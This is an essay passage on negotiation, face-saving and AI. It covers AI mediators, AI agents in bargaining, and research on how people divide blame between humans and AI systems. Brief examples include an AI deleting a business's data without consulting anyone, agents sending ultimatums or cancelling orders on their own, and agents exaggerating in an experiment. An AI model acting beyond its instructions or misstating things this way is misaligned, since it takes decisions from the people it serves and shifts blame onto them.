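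The classic experiment on this subject, Pruitt and Johnson's *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation* (1970), studied 96 undergraduates and dealt mainly with how negotiators see themselves. When a mediator suggested settling halfway between the two sides' positions, the students made substantial concessions. They also conceded more under high time pressure, or when the other negotiator had moved quickly towards agreement. Conceding tended to make people feel personally weak, and the mediator's intervention relieved that feeling, especially in negotiators who were torn about whether to give way.

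A later experiment complicates this. Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, gave some bargainers a strong need to save face and others a weak one. They then compared four arrangements:

- a mediator who makes a suggestion that nobody has to accept
- an arbitrator who makes a binding decision
- a third party who picks the best of the bargainers' own proposals
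- no third party

Bargainers with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention. Among bargainers with a weak need, those who expected arbitration were the most likely to reach agreement.

The two results are compatible because they concern different moments. Pruitt and Johnson's students conceded after the mediator had spoken, while Johnson and Tullar's bargainers were still waiting for someone to step in. The inferred explanation is that a negotiator who badly needs an excuse has reason to put off conceding until the mediator can take responsibility for it.

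A mediator who splits the difference also gives both sides a reason to delay concessions. Suppose the buyer demands a 10% price cut and the supplier offers nothing, so the mediator will propose 5%. If the supplier raises its offer to 4% beforehand, the midpoint becomes 7%, and the supplier loses two percentage points by conceding early. If the packaging companies expect a mediator on Friday, both may therefore be more stubborn on Tuesday.

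### Mediation by screen, robot and language model

People seem willing to accept a machine's help in a negotiation. An experiment at Aarhus University in Denmark recruited 286 people to negotiate in pairs over the breakup of a fictional company. Its two owners wanted the same patent, one for work on Alzheimer's disease and the other for work on diabetes. After a first round of 15 minutes, some pairs took a five-minute break. In the others, each person spent 25 minutes with a mediator. The mediator was a human, software on a screen, or the Telenoid, a small robot with minimal human features that a person operated from another room. Everyone then had up to 30 more minutes to reach a deal.

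All three kinds of mediator used the same program. It asked about the talks, estimated how flexible each side was being and suggested tactics, such as dividing a large issue into smaller ones. The table shows how much each mediator increased agreements compared with the break. An effect size *r* of 0 means no effect, and researchers usually call 0.3 medium.

| | Effect on reaching agreement (*r*) | Satisfaction with the result (out of 7) |
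|---|---|---|
| **Robot** | 0.41 | 5.11 |
| **Screen** | 0.30 | 4.82 |
| **Human** | 0.17 | 4.55 |
| **No mediator** | – | 3.92 |

The difference between the screen and the human was not statistically significant, and the robot's lead over the human was barely significant. Negotiators did not rate any kind of mediator as better at producing a fair agreement. Some of the benefit may have come from the interruption, since the mediated pairs spent 50 minutes apart and the other pairs spent only five.

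In one earlier experiment with a version of the program, its advice did not lead to more agreements than negotiating without it, but where people did agree, they had made larger concessions (*r* = 0.20) and matched more of their opponent's (*r* = 0.22). In another, negotiators who used the program separately reached as many agreements as those with a human mediator, although negotiators found the human more helpful.

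The program advised people on how to negotiate but left the terms to them, so they couldn't tell a boss that the machine had proposed the deal.

A language model could write a proposal. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read recorded arguments between people playing the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. After each exchange, the model rated how badly the dispute needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 in those that people resolved. Hale and colleagues then showed 106 people an intervention by the model and one by an untrained human, without saying which was which, and 71 preferred the model's.

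Untrained people mediated 98 new disputes, and outcomes were better the more closely these mediators behaved as a language model would have. No model mediated a live dispute. The participants also said whether the mediator had helped them keep face, but the same question asked about acting on their principles and negotiating competently, so their answers can't show whether the mediator gave anyone an excuse to concede. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so current ones may write better proposals.

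### Does blame stick to a machine?

If the buyer blames the company's own agent, the excuse works only if other people blame the agent too. Researchers have studied this kind of blame using stories about harmful mistakes and crimes, so applying their findings to a dropped threat is an inference.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a human bank worker whose partner was either another human or an AI system. The pair had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against some applicants, but the story didn't reveal which of the two had caused it. Participants then divided 100 points of responsibility between the two.

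The human received 7 to 14 more points with an AI partner than with a human one, even when participants imagined being that person. In one experiment, they gave themselves 59 points when they imagined working with an AI and 48 when they imagined working with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as having less freedom to choose its actions. In the experiment that measured this perception, it accounted for a little under half of the effect.

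An AI therefore seems to be a worse scapegoat than a colleague, even in one's own mind. It is still some use, since people assigned it about a third to a half of the responsibility.

That may not be enough. In the earlier model of public threats, the buyer would lose 14 by being seen to retreat and only 6 by carrying out the threat, so the buyer carried out every threat. If embarrassment shrinks in proportion to responsibility, a buyer with half to two-thirds of the responsibility would still lose roughly 7 to 9 by retreating, and would still carry out every threat. The 14 is an invented figure, but the example shows how an excuse can be partly believed without changing what the buyer does.

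### Precise orders and loose ones

People judge differently when they know who decided what. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people stories in which someone hacked bank accounts for money, and varied who gave the instruction and who chose the method. The table shows the average blame assigned to the human and the AI, each rated separately out of 100.

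| | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Human orders the AI to hack accounts** | 87 | 47 |
| **Human asks for money, AI decides to hack** | 50 | 74 |
| **AI orders the human to hack accounts** | 87 | 57 |
| **AI asks for money, human decides to hack** | 94 | 26 |

People blamed the human most in every version except the one where the AI both chose the crime and carried it out. That helps explain why Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held the human more responsible. Their stories left the cause unclear, and people seem to blame the human by default when they don't know what happened.

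How much of the blame falls on the buyer could depend heavily on how the order was worded. "Cancel on Friday if they haven't cut the price" specifies both the goal and the method, so most of the blame for a cancellation should fall on the buyer. If the order was only "Get the price down," the agent chose the method and should take much more of the blame. People who want an excuse therefore have a reason to give vague instructions, even though these leave the agent more room to do something they never wanted.

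Describing the AI as a more complicated system also reduces the user's blame. When Carro and Lagnado described it as a language model plus a separate tool that carried out its plans, blame for the human who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also reduced that user's blame. A buyer might therefore avoid more blame by describing the vendor's model and its connection to the ordering system than by saying "the AI did it".

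Giving the agent a personality may also help shift blame to it. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes experiments by Minjoo Joo on real cases, such as software that put racist labels on photos. In some versions, Joo gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People blamed an AI more when they thought its mind was more like a human's. They blamed the company less only when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, not when they rated each party separately. A boss can likewise be annoyed with the agent without being any less annoyed with the buyer.

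### Where the machine's blame goes

A court can't hold an AI system liable, so someone else has to answer for what it did. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where AI had contributed to harm. Each judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI in at least one case. One juror gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting a business's data without checking with anyone first. The supplier might blame its AI for an automatic cancellation in a similar way.

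Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of all of it going to the company that deployed the AI. Many of these jurors had scaled up everyone else's share, but in 27% of judgments the user or the victim received more blame than scaling alone would have given them.

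If the supplier sued over a wrongful cancellation, the company that deployed the agent would count as its manufacturer and the buyer as its user. Some of the agent's blame might therefore fall on the buyer, and some on the supplier too, perhaps for ignoring the ultimatum.

The jurors' tendency to blame the AI was at most weakly related to how human-like they found the AI systems they used themselves (correlations of about 0.1). Joo's larger effect came from asking people about the particular AI in each story, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

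### The moral crumple zone

A person can also end up taking the blame for a machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

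Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators shut off the backup pumps because they believed there was too much water. News reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Elish makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, and about the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

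These are interpretations of famous accidents, so they can't show how often the problem arises. The buyer could face the same problem if the company adds an approval step to its ordering system. Suppose the agent presents the cancellation in a list of forty routine orders, with a note that the supplier has refused to cooperate, and the buyer approves them all. The buyer had little control over the decision, but the log shows their approval. If the contract ends badly, the company and the software vendor can both cite that approval.

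To give the buyer a real choice, an approval step would have to show the cancellation separately from the routine orders and explain what cancelling would cost. The buyer would then deserve more of the blame for approving it and have less of an excuse.

### A mediator's proposal and an agent's instructions

Blaming one's own agent amounts to saying "It wasn't my decision," but the company chose the agent and can produce its instructions. A boss who finds that the buyer told the agent to threaten the supplier will not accept that the agent made the threat on its own. If the agent did exaggerate, as the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment sometimes did, the log will support the buyer's excuse.

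The excuse also hurts the buyer's credibility with the supplier. If the buyer explains that the agent sent the ultimatum without permission, the buyer can back out of that threat, but the supplier has reason to doubt the next one.

A buyer who accepts an AI mediator's proposal can give a different excuse, that the proposal was fair. The buyer doesn't deny making the decision but gives a good reason for it, much as presidents in surveys lost less support for backing down when they said new information justified it. Neither side wrote the proposal, so the buyer gave no instruction that contradicts the excuse. We can learn little about this excuse from the studies of blame, because people in them were explaining a harm. A machine's suggestion doesn't make a crime acceptable, but the price freeze could be reasonable whoever thought of it.

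The mediator has to look independent, however. If the manufacturer provides the software, the supplier's board will probably regard it as the manufacturer's agent. The trade association could run it, or the two companies could choose a provider together when they sign their contract, before either knows which of them will need it.

What the parties tell the mediator could also cause trouble. If the buyer admits that replacing the supplier would take months, the mediator can find terms more easily, but the admission is then recorded in a log. The companies could avoid this by settling the terms by phone and asking the mediator to propose what they have already agreed. Each could then show its boss a proposal from a third party, but this would mislead the boss about where the terms came from.

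A party can also blame the other side's machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggested that British MPs might have expected voters to forgive a retreat from an automated nuclear threat. A supplier could similarly tell its board that the buyer's agent was going to cancel whatever anyone said. The buyer would be glad to confirm this, since doing so would make its next ultimatum more believable.

### When everyone has the same excuse

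Human mediators are expensive and hard to find, so people tend not to hire one for a dispute over a packaging discount. An AI mediator could be cheap enough to use in every dispute, but its proposals might then lose their value as an excuse for conceding.

Suppose the boss thinks half of all buyers are firm negotiators and half are weak. Firm buyers accept the mediator's terms in 40% of disputes, because the terms are good. As long as weak buyers do the same, the boss can't tell from an acceptance which kind a buyer is. Then weak buyers learn how useful the excuse is and start accepting 80% of the time. When a buyer accepts, the boss should now think there is a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, chance that the buyer is weak. Firm buyers don't want to be mistaken for weak ones, so they begin to avoid the mediator. If they accept only 20% of the time, that chance rises to 80%, and accepting even a fair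 proposal becomes embarrassing.

The company could prevent this by making mediation routine. If the contract sends every dispute to the mediator, and firm and weak buyers both accept the mediator's terms 95% of the time, the boss again can't tell from an acceptance whether the buyer is firm or weak. The excuse is weakest when mediation is optional and everyone knows why people choose it.

Routine mediation would strengthen the other incentive, to hold out before the mediator arrives. A buyer who wants a 5% discount and expects the mediator to split the difference will ask for 10%, and a supplier who knows this will open by demanding a price increase. A third party who must choose one side's proposal, as in one of Johnson and Tullar's arrangements, discourages extreme proposals because they are likely to lose. But the losing side must accept terms its opponent wrote, which are harder to present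 as a neutral party's idea.

Blaming one's own agent would lose credibility faster, because making the excuse routine wouldn't help. Once enough buyers had said that their software sent an ultimatum by mistake, suppliers could reasonably ignore any ultimatum until a person confirmed it. The buyer would then have to confirm the threat personally and could no longer blame the agent for it.
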